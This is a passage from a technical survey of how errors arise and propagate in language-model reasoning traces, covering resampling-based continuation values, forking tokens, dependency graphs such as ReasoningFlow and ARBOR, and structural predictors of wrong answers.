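The onsets are harder to reconcile with the idea that recovery is lost late, since Zhu and colleagues counted only errors that prevented a correct final answer. But a judge reading a finished trace can tell only that the error was never repaired in that trace, and other continuations from the same point might have repaired it.

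Models can also go wrong late, after reaching a correct solution. *ARBOR* (2026) reports that 15% to 31% of Qwen3-8B's failing traces, depending on the group of traces, contained a complete correct solution.

Part of the difference probably comes from which traces each study counts. The medians of 70% and 75% exclude problems the models could not solve even from the start, which account for more than half of the wrong traces. If those traces counted as unrecoverable from step 0, the median position would be zero for both models. The onsets come from a much weaker 1.5-billion-parameter model attempting competition problems, many of which may have been too hard for it from the start.

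Sampling noise also tends to make the loss of recovery look later than it is. V*_t is a maximum, so one lucky rollout near the end of a trace can make every earlier step count as recoverable. If the true value is 0.05 at each of the last five prefixes, and each gets 8 rollouts, the chance that at least one of the 40 succeeds is 87%, and one success in 8 is above the threshold. Subhnil and colleagues reduced this problem by using 16 rollouts at some prefixes, but more than 80% had only 8.

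It is still unclear how long models usually have between making an error and losing the chance to recover. The two studies used different models, problems and ways of dividing traces, and neither measured both events in the same traces. To test this directly, researchers could mark the first wrong step in each trace, then resample from just before it and from several points after it. If the gap is usually long, there is time to catch many errors while the model is still writing.

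### Tokens that change the answer

A step of 400 tokens is too long to show which words changed the outcome. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled at every token instead. They had GPT-3.5 write one answer to each question. At each position in that answer, they considered up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5% each, and sampled 30 continuations from each. A *forking token* is one where a different choice leads to a very different distribution of final answers.

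One question required the model to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. Before the model named anyone, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The model then wrote "Mia Sara", who was born on 19 June 1967, and the distribution of final answers shifted abruptly to Mia Sara. The next step contained another false claim, that she had appeared in a particular film, but this second error made no difference because the answer was already settled.

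A forking token can change which continuation the model is likely to write even if it contains no mistake. In one arithmetic problem, the likely answer changed depending on whether the model opened a bracket to add a detail that the solution didn't need.

The researchers used a statistical test for abrupt changes in the distribution of answers. They found at least one such change in none of the answers on a simple coin-flipping task, 27% on GSM8K, 43% on MMLU and 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names. These figures are rough because each task had only about 30 questions.

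They also estimated how often a model would complete an answer without choosing a token that strongly shifts the distribution. The average was 13% to 33%, depending on the task. These estimates may exaggerate how unstable the answers are, because the formula weights each sampled continuation by its probability even though sampling already favours probable continuations. A few continuations can therefore dominate an estimate and make a shift look larger than it is.

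### Sentences that steer a trace

Bogdan and colleagues resampled at the level of sentences. For each sentence S, they compared 100 rollouts that kept it with 100 that started just before it and so could replace it. From the second group, they used only rollouts whose replacement sentence had a different meaning. The importance of S is

importance(S) = D_KL(answers when S is replaced ‖ answers when S is kept)

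D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they differ more. It measures influence in either direction, so a harmful sentence and a helpful one can have the same score. Finding the harmful ones also requires checking whether accuracy went up or down.

An older method that needs less compute stops the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. By that measure, calculations matter most. Resampling instead gives the highest scores to sentences that make a plan or express doubt, including those where the model backtracks. Once a model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the necessary calculations in any rollout, so no single calculation changes the outcome much. Bogdan and colleagues call the influential sentences "thought anchors".

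In the problem about the number of binary digits in hexadecimal 66666, the chance of a correct answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model worked toward the wrong answer, 20. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. Forcing the model to answer at that point didn't reveal the change, because it hadn't yet done the conversion and couldn't give the right answer. The model then calculated the decimal value, 419,430, and found that it needs 19 binary digits. It noticed the conflict with 20, checked its arithmetic, and then explained why 20 was wrong. Sentence 13 mattered because it started a second solution, which led the model to the error in the first.

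They also used the network's attention to look for important sentences. Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which separately determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. For every head, they averaged the attention that each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate on a few sentences, usually ones that plan, express doubt or check a result. Disabling these heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random ones.

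A second, more direct measure blocks all attention to one sentence and records how much the model's predictions for later tokens change. This tests whether later sentences use that sentence, which the amount of attention alone can't establish.

Neither measure agrees closely with resampling. The correlation was 0.22 for receiver heads and 0.20 for blocked attention, rising to 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider the figures for blocked attention substantial, because the measures capture partly different effects and the resampling scores are noisy. Still, the correlations are too low for attention to replace rollouts in judging a particular sentence. A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it gets, and blocking attention puts the network in a state that didn't occur in training.

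These results come mainly from 20 traces by DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, on ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), adds repeated resampling to measure how resilient a sentence is.

### The cost of resampling

Suppose that a researcher takes K rollouts from each of m evenly spaced prefixes of a trace with T tokens. If the rollouts end at about the same length as the original, each writes half the trace on average, so the total is roughly

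tokens generated ≈ K · m · T / 2

Sampling 128 rollouts at each of 20 prefixes takes 12.8 million tokens for a 10,000-token trace and about 164 million for a 128,000-token trace. Resampling at every token is expensive even for short answers. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens, or $2, for each GPT-3.5 answer, so they analysed few answers.

Finding only the first unrecoverable step takes far fewer rollouts, because a search can skip most prefixes. Bisection tests a prefix near the middle, then continues in the half where recovery must have been lost. In the worked example, it would test step 3 (six successes), step 5 (none) and step 4 (one), finding the step after testing three prefixes instead of seven.

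Subhnil and colleagues tried a search of this kind, restricted to every second step before the final bisection, on 818 traces from Qwen3-4B. It came within two steps of the first unrecoverable step in 80.4% of traces, using 6.6 prefixes on average. At 4 or 8 rollouts per prefix, that is about 26 or 53 rollouts per trace, compared with 2,560 for a full curve with 128 rollouts at each of 20 prefixes.

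However, the search reused the rollouts that had defined the first unrecoverable step, so the 80.4% measures how well the search reproduces the full scan. A search with fresh rollouts would probably agree with the scan less often. Bisection can also go wrong if the estimated value dips below the threshold at one prefix and rises back above it at a later one.

The larger practical obstacle is that calculating continuation values requires the correct answer. Without it, a researcher can still measure how often rollouts agree with the trace's own answer, which Bachmann and colleagues call stability. But correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, since a model can settle on a wrong answer early. Agreement among rollouts can still help choose an answer. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) completes a trace from many intermediate points and takes the most common result, which raised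 accuracy by up to 13% on AIME 2024 and 10% on AIME 2025.

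## Tracing an error through a graph of dependencies

A *dependency graph* shows which earlier steps each step of a trace uses. A reader can use it to follow a wrong step forward and see whether the answer relies on that step. Resampling addresses a similar question but needs many rollouts and the correct answer, whereas a graph needs only one finished trace. However, the graph's links come from reading the text, so some will be wrong, and even a correct link doesn't establish that the network used the earlier step.

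### Building a graph

Building and using a graph takes four stages:

1. Cut the trace into steps.
2. Label the role of each step. A calculation can be wrong, but a plan such as "let me try x = 2" is neither true nor false.
3. Link each step to the earlier steps it uses, ideally the smallest set that a reader would need in order to judge it.
4. Mark the wrong steps, and follow the links from each one towards the answer.

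Suppose a theatre has 14 rows of 6 seats downstairs and 5 rows of 9 seats in the balcony. Asked for the number of seats, a model writes:

| Step | Text | Uses | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The average row has (6 + 9) / 2 = 7.5 seats." | Problem | No, because most rows have 6 |
| 2 | "With 19 rows that makes 142.5 seats, which is impossible." | Step 1 | Follows from step 1 |
| 3 | "Count each floor instead. Downstairs: 14 × 6 = 84." | Problem | Yes |
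| 4 | "Balcony: 5 × 9 = 54." | Problem | No, it is 45 |
| 5 | "Together: 84 + 54 = 138." | Steps 3 and 4 | Follows from steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | "The theatre has 138 seats." | Step 5 | Follows from step 5 |

The correct answer is 129. Steps 1 and 2 form an abandoned branch, so the error in step 1 doesn't affect the answer. Two lines of reasoning merge at step 5, and the error in step 4 reaches the answer through that step. A verifier that looked for the first wrong step would return step 1, but the error to fix is in step 4. Fixing it requires redoing steps 4 to 6 but not step 3.

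The links also need labels. An annotator might reasonably link step 2 to step 3, because step 2 prompts the change of plan in step 3. But step 3 uses none of step 2's numbers, so a program that followed every link would wrongly trace the answer back to step 1.

An error can also have a path to the answer without making the answer wrong. If the question were whether the theatre has more than 100 seats, the model would use the false total of 138 and still correctly answer yes.

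### ReasoningFlow's labels

Lee and colleagues developed a detailed labelling scheme for such graphs, called ReasoningFlow. It has eight labels for steps: reasoning, planning, reflection (a comment on earlier steps), fact (something recalled from memory), restatement, assumption, example and conclusion. A ninth label marks the text of the problem. The 14 labels for links fall into four groups:

| Group | Labels | What the later step does |
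|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer, execute, restate, elaborate-fact, exemplify | Draws a conclusion from the earlier step, carries out its plan, repeats it, adds detail or gives an example |
| Plan | proceed, verify, decompose, backtrack | Plans what to do next, starts a check, splits a plan into parts or tries an alternative |
| Reflect | positive, negative, uncertain | Approves of the earlier step, rejects it or expresses uncertainty about it |
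| Validate | support, attack | Reaches the same claim independently, or contradicts or corrects it |

The "assumption" label distinguishes deliberately false premises from mistakes. In a proof by contradiction, the model assumes something false to refute it, and a judge that ignored the label could count the whole argument as a series of errors. Process reward models handle such distinctions badly. When Lee and colleagues tested them on these traces, 24% to 51% of the steps the models flagged were plans or reflections.

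Four of the researchers first labelled 31 traces by hand, with two people working separately on each. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.89 for steps and 0.92 for links. Gemini models then labelled 1,260 traces from three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B) and two other models (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3). Each of the five had answered 30 AIME questions, 198 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond and 24 debate questions.

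The automatic labels are less reliable than the human ones. Compared with the hand-labelled traces, they had an F1 of 0.865 for steps and 0.646 for links. When a person edited 30 of the automatic graphs, the scores were 0.909 for steps and 0.869 for links, but someone correcting a graph is likely to leave doubtful links alone. The best model for labelling links kept failing on 289 traces, so Lee and colleagues used another model for those, with an F1 of 0.583.

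A program can trace an error along a path only if it finds every link. If it finds 65% of the links and misses the rest at random, it will find all the links of a three-link path only 27% of the time. Errors will therefore tend to look unused even when later steps used them.

### What happened to the errors

For the mathematics and science questions, Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each reasoning step was correct, seeing only the steps within two links of it. Lee and colleagues then sorted the wrong steps by whether a path led from them to an answer, and whether that answer was right. The first row below gives their published figures for the three reasoning models. The second row totals the counts in their appendix, which cover 8,134 errors.

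| | Unused | Used, correct answer | Used, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over models and benchmarks | 79.6% | 6.0% | 14.4% |
| All errors counted equally | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |

The averages give GPT-oss-120B's 61 errors on AIME the same weight as QwQ-32B's 3,398 on GPQA. Lee and colleagues report that 32.8% of the errors with a path to an answer led to a correct one, but the first row implies 29% (6.0 / 20.4). The figures differ because 32.8% is the average of six separate rates, which range from 9% (2 of 22 errors, for GPT-oss-120B on AIME) to 48% (12 of 25, for QwQ-32B on AIME). Counting all 1,403 such errors equally gives 34.9%.

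By any of these calculations, about four in five errors were unused. Lee and colleagues checked 30 of the unused errors by hand. In 12 cases the model had switched to another strategy, in 10 it had corrected the error, in three it had rejected the underlying assumption, and in two the error was an irrelevant fact. Only the remaining three looked unused because a link was missing, so the weak labelling of links probably doesn't account for the main result. When GPT-5.1 instead of Gemini labelled DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, the unused share rose only from 89.3% to 89.7%.

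The split of used errors between wrong and correct answers is much less certain. With GPT-5.1's labels, the share leading to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, and the share leading to a correct one rose from 3.7% to 9.2%. Of 153 steps the judge had marked as errors, people rated 61% as clear errors, 19% as partly wrong and 20% as not errors. At that rate, about 1,600 of the 8,134 marked errors would be false alarms, more than three times the 489 in the "used, correct answer" column. When the judge wrongly marks a sound step in a sound solution, the step counts as an error that was used without harm, so many of those 489 may not be errors.

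About 95% of the errors come from GPQA, where the model chooses from four options. Lee and colleagues suggest that the multiple-choice format makes it easier to reach a correct answer despite a mistake in the reasoning, such as a badly transcribed molecule.

The models without reasoning training mostly had a smaller share of unused errors. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 34% of errors on AIME were unused and 63% led to a wrong answer. DeepSeek-V3 was similar on GPQA, where 29% of its errors were unused and 60% led to a wrong answer. On AIME, however, 90% of its errors were unused, so models without reasoning training can also abandon a faulty line of work.

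### Corrections along the way

Reasoning models often check a step soon after writing it. Lee and colleagues counted 19.1 of these local checks per trace, and 6.1 checks of a complete answer. When the model explicitly corrected an earlier statement, the original was correct 64% of the time and the replacement 84%. The replacements were also more likely to be used in reaching a correct final answer (20% against 5%).

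These local corrections appear more useful than the late reflection that Kang and colleagues measured, which mostly confirmed an answer the model already had. But models also "corrected" many statements that were already right. Their comments on a step were also only a rough guide to whether it was correct. Steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the model approved of them, 66.2% when it was uncertain and 45.6% when it rejected them. The gap between approved and rejected steps also depends on which model labels them. On DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, it was 29 points with Gemini's labels and 15 with GPT-5.1's.

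### Tracking the state of a puzzle

ReasoningFlow relies on language models to decide which steps are wrong and which steps use them. For some puzzles, ordinary code can make many of these decisions. *ARBOR* introduces a method that tracks the state of a solution as the model works, such as which cells of a logic grid it has filled in. It covers three tasks: ZebraLogic, a set of logic grid puzzles; the 24 Game, in which the model must make 24 from four numbers; and PlanBench, which includes tasks such as rearranging stacks of blocks. The main results come from 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B.

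First, a language model assigns each step one of seven operations: derive (add a result), assume (open a branch), verify (record the outcome of a check), prune (close a branch), confirm (commit to an answer), restate, and meta (a remark such as "let me see"). Its labels matched at least 89% of the reference labels on every task, under a scoring rule that doesn't count confusions as errors if they make no difference later.

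A program then applies each operation to a tree. Every node holds a result and the state reached at that point, and sits below the result or assumption it depends on. Because the program compares states, it can recognise a step that is repeated in different wording. In one 24 Game trace, the model tried (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) = 30 and rejected it, then tried (2 * 3) * (2 + 3) = 30 three steps later. The program counted the second attempt as a repetition of the first.

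Three tests, which the paper calls oracles, use the rules of the task to check the tree:

- *Sound*: does this result follow from the current state and the rules?
- *Viable*: can the model still reach a correct solution from here?
- *Accept*: is the answer correct and complete?

The "viable" test resembles the continuation value, but it depends on whether a correct solution exists rather than how likely the model is to find one, so a branch can pass even if the model would almost never complete it.

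The tree and the tests define 11 types of failure. In the table, "tokens opened" is the median share of the trace that follows from one failure. For an abandoned branch, this includes everything the model writes before returning to the branch. The odds ratio compares traces that contain the failure with traces that don't, matched for length and task. If one in five traces without the failure ends in a wrong answer, an odds ratio of 2.9 means that about two in five traces with it do.

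| Failure | What the model does | Tokens opened | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Repetition** | | | |
| Re-derivation | Derives a result again | 0.3% | 0.98 |
| Derive after prune | Builds on a hypothesis it has rejected | 0.4% | 0.66 |
| Redundant re-verification | Repeats a check although nothing has changed | 0.3% | 0.37 |
| Subgoal churn | Returns to a subgoal without making progress | 0.3% | 1.28 |
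| **Underthinking** | | | |
| Branch abandonment | Leaves a hypothesis that could still succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Subgoal abandonment | Drops an achievable subgoal and never completes it | 46.7% | 1.24 |
| Post-answer attempt | Keeps searching or checking after finding a correct solution | 0.7% | 0.08 |
| **Unsupported deduction** | | | |
| Premature finalization | Commits to an answer that its own results or the task contradict | 4.9% | 10.12 |
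| Infeasible derivation | Derives something its earlier results don't permit | 2.6% | 2.90 |
| False rejection | Rejects a viable hypothesis for a false reason | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| False verdict | Records an outcome of a check that its own results contradict | 0.4% | 1.70 |

### Precision compared with a process reward model

Four language-model researchers judged samples of the flagged steps and confirmed 78% of those that ARBOR had flagged as unsupported deductions, but only 9% of those flagged by a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. In one ZebraLogic trace, step 90 contradicted an assumption from step 66. The process reward model missed the contradiction and flagged step 112, which correctly withdrew the assumption.

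ARBOR had an advantage in this comparison because its tests can use the puzzle's solution or run a planner, while the process reward model receives only text and was trained on mathematics problems. The researchers also made the process reward model flag the lowest-scoring 1% to 2% of steps in every trace, even when the trace contained no error. The samples were small, at 45 steps per method. The result shows that access to the state of the solution helps a great deal, but not that ARBOR would beat a process reward model on ordinary mathematics.

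ARBOR did much worse on abandoned branches and subgoals. The researchers confirmed only 32% of these, compared with 27% for a simple search for words like "alternatively". They often couldn't tell from the text whether the branch was still viable. According to the "viable" test, half of the steps containing such words left a branch that could no longer succeed. Discouraging a model from using these words would therefore suppress good changes of plan about as often as bad ones.

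### Why some failures cost correctness and others cost tokens

An infeasible derivation does harm because the model seldom catches it. Depending on the task, the model never later checked between 40% and 59% of these steps. When it did check one, it wrongly accepted it 89% of the time on ZebraLogic, 57% on the 24 Game and 49% on PlanBench. Including the unchecked steps, the first later check caught 5%, 24% and 31% of infeasible derivations respectively. Lee and colleagues' more favourable figures cover only cases where a model explicitly corrected an error, so they don't measure how many errors it missed.

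The next table gives the share of answers that depend on at least one infeasible derivation.

| Task | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 35% | 15% |
| 24 Game | 65% | 1% |
| PlanBench | 79% | 13% |

Puzzle difficulty doesn't explain the association between infeasible derivations and wrong answers, because the odds ratio was even higher, at 4.57, among puzzles that Qwen3-8B sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong. The odds ratio of 10.12 for premature finalization is less informative, because committing to a wrong answer is part of the definition. It falls to 2.11 if we count only commitments that the model later revised.

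Most infeasible derivations still did not affect the committed answer, since only 6% to 14% lay on the path to it. This result supports Lee and colleagues' finding that most errors are unused, and it comes from different tasks and a mostly mechanical way of tracing dependencies.

Abandoning a viable branch doesn't add a false result to the solution, but it does lead the model to write extra text. The model can still find another route or return to the branch, which it did in 43% of cases on ZebraLogic, 71% on the 24 Game and 22% on PlanBench. False rejections are similar, except that the model returned much less often, in 21%, 18% and 1.5% of cases respectively.

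A false rejection can affect the answer without being one of its premises. If a model wrongly rules out the right approach and then reasons flawlessly from a poor one, a search for faulty premises won't find the cause.

Abandoning a branch may still make a correct answer less likely. The odds ratios compare traces of equal length, but abandoning a branch makes a trace longer, so they leave out any harm from the extra length. They also exclude traces that ran out of tokens, although tokens wasted on abandoned branches can prevent a correct answer when the limit is tight. On ZebraLogic, where the limit was 8,192 tokens, 27% of all traces ran out, and only about 3% finished with a wrong answer.

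ARBOR's main limitation is that it needs tasks with checkable states and a finite set of possibilities, which excludes mathematical proofs and most open-ended work. Its parser is also tuned to Qwen3 models and would need to be retuned and checked again for others. ReasoningFlow can handle a much wider range of traces, but it has no comparable way to test whether a step is sound or a branch is viable.

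### Wrong links where lines of reasoning merge

A merge point is often a bottleneck, and a wrong link there can misdirect the search for an error. In the theatre example, leaving out the link from step 4 to step 5 would make the damaging error look unused. Adding a link from step 2 to step 5 would make step 1 look like a cause too.

*Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Fu and Wu, 2026) tested how well models draw such graphs, using 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Each node in the graphs contains a smaller question, its answer and the supporting paragraphs. The next table shows the share of correct links that three models recovered when they had to build the whole graph themselves.

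| Shape of the correct graph | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merge point | 70% | 78% | 91% |
| One merge point | 35% | 45% | 84% |
| Larger or with several merge points | 35% | 51% | 82% |

Questions with a merge point also tend to need more steps, which could itself make them harder. But merge points made the steps harder to connect even among questions with the same number of steps, where the models found about as many of the steps but recovered a smaller share of the links between them.

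Even when given all the correct steps, Llama-3.1-70B often skipped an intermediate one. The main fault in 19% of its graphs was a shortcut in place of a correct link, usually straight to the final answer. Someone tracing an error through such a graph could miss the step that passed it on.

Liu and colleagues also measured how wrong links affect a calculation that uses the graph. Their method samples several answers to each smaller question, given the answers to the questions it depends on, and combines the probabilities to choose a final answer. On 446 graphs where Llama-3.1-70B's links were plausible but not exactly right, using those links instead of the correct ones lowered the final answers' F1 score for overlapping words from 65.7 to 59.9. When the graph was only part of the prompt, the wrong links made almost no difference (scores of 62.2 and 62.0), probably because the model could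 ignore them.

When the links are correct, the same method could help locate errors. When the final answer was wrong, the intermediate step with the lowest confidence was the first wrong one 70% of the time. However, each question has only a few steps, which makes the first wrong one easier to pick out. QwQ-32B's graphs for AIME questions average 456 steps, so there are far more places for both errors and wrong links.

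### Whether the links match the network's computation

A graph drawn from the text describes how the argument fits together for a reader. Two studies blocked the model's attention to particular steps to test whether the graph also describes what influences the model.

Lee and colleagues applied the masking measure from *Thought Anchors*, which blocks one step at a time, to traces by QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores predicted ReasoningFlow's links no better than linking each step to the nearest few before it. The researchers then examined 30 pairs of steps that had very high masking scores but no link in the graph. The graph was missing a link in 23% of these pairs, and in the rest, the text contained no direct link between the two steps.

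In *KisMATH*, Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) found a clearer effect by testing many steps at once. Their graphs contain only mathematical expressions. A program builds each graph backwards from the answer, linking two expressions if they are identical or share a part, as "4" and "4 + 5" do. The researchers built graphs for 1,671 problems from GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, using correct solutions written by OpenAI's o3. They then ran these solutions through fifteen open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, blocking attention to every expression in the working that was part of the graph.

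Blocking the expressions made all 15 models less certain of the answer on all three problem sets. On GSM8K, it changed the first token of the answer in 70.9% of cases on average, whereas blocking all the other text changed it in 10.3%. On MATH-500 and AIME, the two usually did not differ significantly. The words between the formulas matter more there, since they often contain part of the argument.

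This is good evidence that models use the expressions in written working, but weaker evidence that the links between them are right. The blocked expressions often include the final result, so part of the effect may come from preventing the model from copying it. The matching rule is also very permissive. An average AIME graph has 51 nodes and 567 links, about 11 per node, compared with 1.3 to 2.0 per step in ReasoningFlow. Many of the AIME links probably join expressions that happen to share a number.

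Saha and colleagues also found that models tend to assign higher probabilities to the expressions along a path in the graph than to random tokens from the rest of the solution. They interpret this as evidence that the models represent a similar structure internally. But the expressions on a path overlap with earlier ones by construction, and repeated numbers are easier to predict than most words, so models could produce this result without representing a graph.

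The two studies are compatible because blocking all the expressions tests whether the model needs the working, while blocking one step at a time tests which later steps depend on it. Neither study tested how an error propagates, since *KisMATH* used only correct solutions and Lee and colleagues' masking experiment did not single out wrong steps. A more direct test would correct one wrong step, let the model rewrite what follows, and check whether only the steps that depend on it change.

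## Predicting a wrong answer from the structure of a trace

To follow an error through a dependency graph, we need to know which steps are wrong. Several research groups have tried to predict wrong answers without knowing this, using only the arrangement of the steps. Suppose we delete the text of every step and keep only its position, its links to other steps and perhaps a label such as "check". If we can still predict a wrong answer from what remains, a monitor could flag the trace without knowledge of the subject or access to the correct answer.

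Predictions based on a trace's structure can look better than they are. Wrong traces are usually longer than correct ones, and nearly any count (of branches, checks or changes of plan) rises with length. Hard questions also produce longer traces and more wrong answers. A useful structural measure therefore has to predict errors better than length alone does, and it has to distinguish wrong traces from correct ones for the same question.

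### Turning a trace into a tree

*What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LCoT2Tree, an early method for long traces. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, first condenses the trace into a numbered outline. A program splits the trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". DeepSeek-V3 then matches each piece to one or more points in the outline and labels it as continuing the previous piece, exploring, backtracking or verifying. The program then arranges the pieces as a tree. A piece that matches a later point in the outline goes below the previous piece. If the trace has reached point 3 and returns to point 2, the new piece starts another branch under the latest piece at point 1.

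A graph neural network then predicts from the tree whether the answer is correct. Each node starts with a short list of numbers describing it, such as its position. In every round, the network uses a set of weights to combine each node's numbers with those of the nodes linked to it. In the theatre problem, the first round would pass information about steps 3 and 4 to step 5, where they merge, and the second would pass it on to step 6. After the last round, the network combines the numbers from all the nodes into a probability that the answer is correct. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit traces with known outcomes.

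Jiang and colleagues tested the method on five reasoning models and four benchmarks, with 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong responses for each combination of model and benchmark. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions based on length alone were right 69.0% of the time on average, and those based on the tree were right 74.7% of the time. The tree improved on length by 7 to 15 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but by less than 2 points on programming problems, where length already worked well.

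Part of the gain may come from recognising the kind of question. A classifier using the same trees distinguished mathematics traces from science traces 83.5% of the time, compared with 50.5% using length. MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, so a classifier that recognised the harder ones could predict more wrong answers in them without detecting any flaw in the reasoning. A second test avoids this problem by comparing ten answers to the same programming question. Choosing the answer with the best tree was more accurate than choosing the shortest answer, by 4.6 points for one model and 5.3 for another.

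Wrong traces varied in shape. In some, a single node had a great many branches or the model kept reworking one step. Others went almost straight to the answer or skipped steps. A trace's tree can also look sound even though the model misread the problem or made an arithmetic error.

### Allowing lines of reasoning to merge

A tree gives each node only one parent, so it can't represent a step that combines two lines of reasoning, such as the total in the theatre problem. Banfi and colleagues developed CoT2Graph to include such steps. They use a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to check for every pair of steps whether the earlier one contributes to the later one. The model also labels each link as an inference, background knowledge, an observation, a reflection on the reasoning or a repetition, and rates its strength from 0 to 10. A program then merges steps that repeat each other.

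For each step, the classifier gets six numbers, which describe the step's position and how many links run into and out of it. For each link, it gets the label and strength. It receives none of the text. Banfi and colleagues trained it on up to 445 traces at a time and tested it on 100 others, repeating this with 11 different splits of the data. The table shows how often three methods correctly predicted whether an answer to a GPQA science question was right.

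| Model that wrote the traces | Length alone | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9% | 68.2% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6% | 62.9% | 65.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |

These accuracies overstate how well the graph predicts wrong answers. If one outcome is more common than the other, a classifier can score well by favouring it. Macro F1 corrects for this by giving both outcomes equal weight, and random guessing scores about 50. CoT2Graph scored 62.0, 58.2 and 51.5 for the three models, so it was barely better than chance for MiMo-7B-RL.

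The links also add little. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, a simpler classifier that averaged the same features without passing information along the links was right 68.4% of the time. Doing so added 2.1 points, which is within the variation between splits. Hiding only the "inference" label lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, but hiding all the labels lowered it by only 4.4, which also suggests that differences of a few points mean little here.

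CoT2Graph's stronger result comes from choosing among five traces for the same MMLU-Pro question, where differences in question difficulty can't explain its success. A random choice was correct 43.2% of the time, and a perfect choice would have reached 68.3%. CoT2Graph reached 54.5%, which was 2.9 points better than the best single alternative, a difference of about five of the 180 test questions. Combining it with the model's average uncertainty about each token raised accuracy to 56.1%.

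### Overloaded steps and early planning

To find out which steps the classifier relied on, Banfi and colleagues searched for the smallest set of steps that would preserve each prediction. For traces it correctly predicted to succeed, the important steps were mostly in the first 20% to 25% of the trace. These steps typically restated the problem formally, divided it into parts or chose a strategy, and many later steps drew on them. For traces it correctly predicted to fail, the important steps were nearer the middle and had many incoming links. Banfi and colleagues call these steps overloaded because they merge many lines of reasoning.

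An overloaded step is plausibly risky because any of the results it combines could be wrong. If it combines eight earlier results and each is right 95% of the time, all eight are right only 66% of the time, assuming independent errors. But the explanations only show which steps affected the classifier's prediction, and Banfi and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish that those steps caused the language model's wrong answer. Part of the pattern also results from how the graphs are built. Before the program merges repetitions, links run only forwards, so early steps have more steps to lead to and late steps have more to draw on. Researchers could test whether overloading causes errors by making a model combine its results a few at a time and checking whether it reaches more correct answers.

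Structure is a very poor guide to which step is wrong. Banfi and colleagues trained a second network to classify individual steps. It recognised 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of "hallucinated" ones, which here means steps containing any error, including a wrong calculation. The low figure makes sense because correcting 54 to 45 in the theatre problem would change the answer without changing any links between steps. A suspicious structure can justify checking a trace more closely, but finding the error still requires reading the trace or resampling.

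### Abandoned branches

In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) use a much simpler measure, the failed-step fraction:

failed-step fraction = number of steps in failed branches / number of all steps

If 5 of a trace's 16 steps belong to failed branches, the fraction is 5/16, or about 31%. "Failed" means the model abandoned the branch, not that its steps are wrong. In the theatre problem, steps 1 and 2 count as failed, so the fraction is 2/6. Step 4 doesn't count as failed, even though it contains the error that makes the answer wrong.

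Feng and colleagues collected 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 science questions. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to draw a graph of each trace and mark the failed steps. To control for difficulty, they compared each trace only with others for the same question, by subtracting the question's average from each trace's values.

For most models, shorter traces and traces with less reviewing of earlier work were more often correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, because its mathematics traces were more often correct with more reviewing. A lower failed-step fraction went with higher accuracy in all ten models on both mathematics and science, most consistently on the harder mathematics questions. But Feng and colleagues tested each measure separately, and traces with many abandoned branches also tend to be long, so the failed-step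 fraction may predict accuracy partly because it correlates with length.

They then sampled 64 traces per question and chose the one with the lowest fraction. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, this raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over choosing at random, usually more than choosing by length or reviewing did. They describe this as causal evidence, but a measure that only correlates with correct answers would produce the same gain, because choosing among finished traces doesn't change them.

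### Removing a failed branch

Editing the traces tests causation better. Feng and colleagues took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, and cut each one off at the end of a failed branch. They made a second version without the branch and a third with a short summary in its place. The model continued each version eight times. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the correct answer.

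| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-oss-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch raised the continuation value by 8 to 14 points. In three of the four rows, replacing the branch with a summary kept most of the gain, so the harm in those rows seems to come more from the branch's full text than from the information about what the model tried.

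Even if the answer uses nothing from an abandoned branch of the dependency graph, the branch may still lower the chance of a correct answer by influencing what the model tries next.

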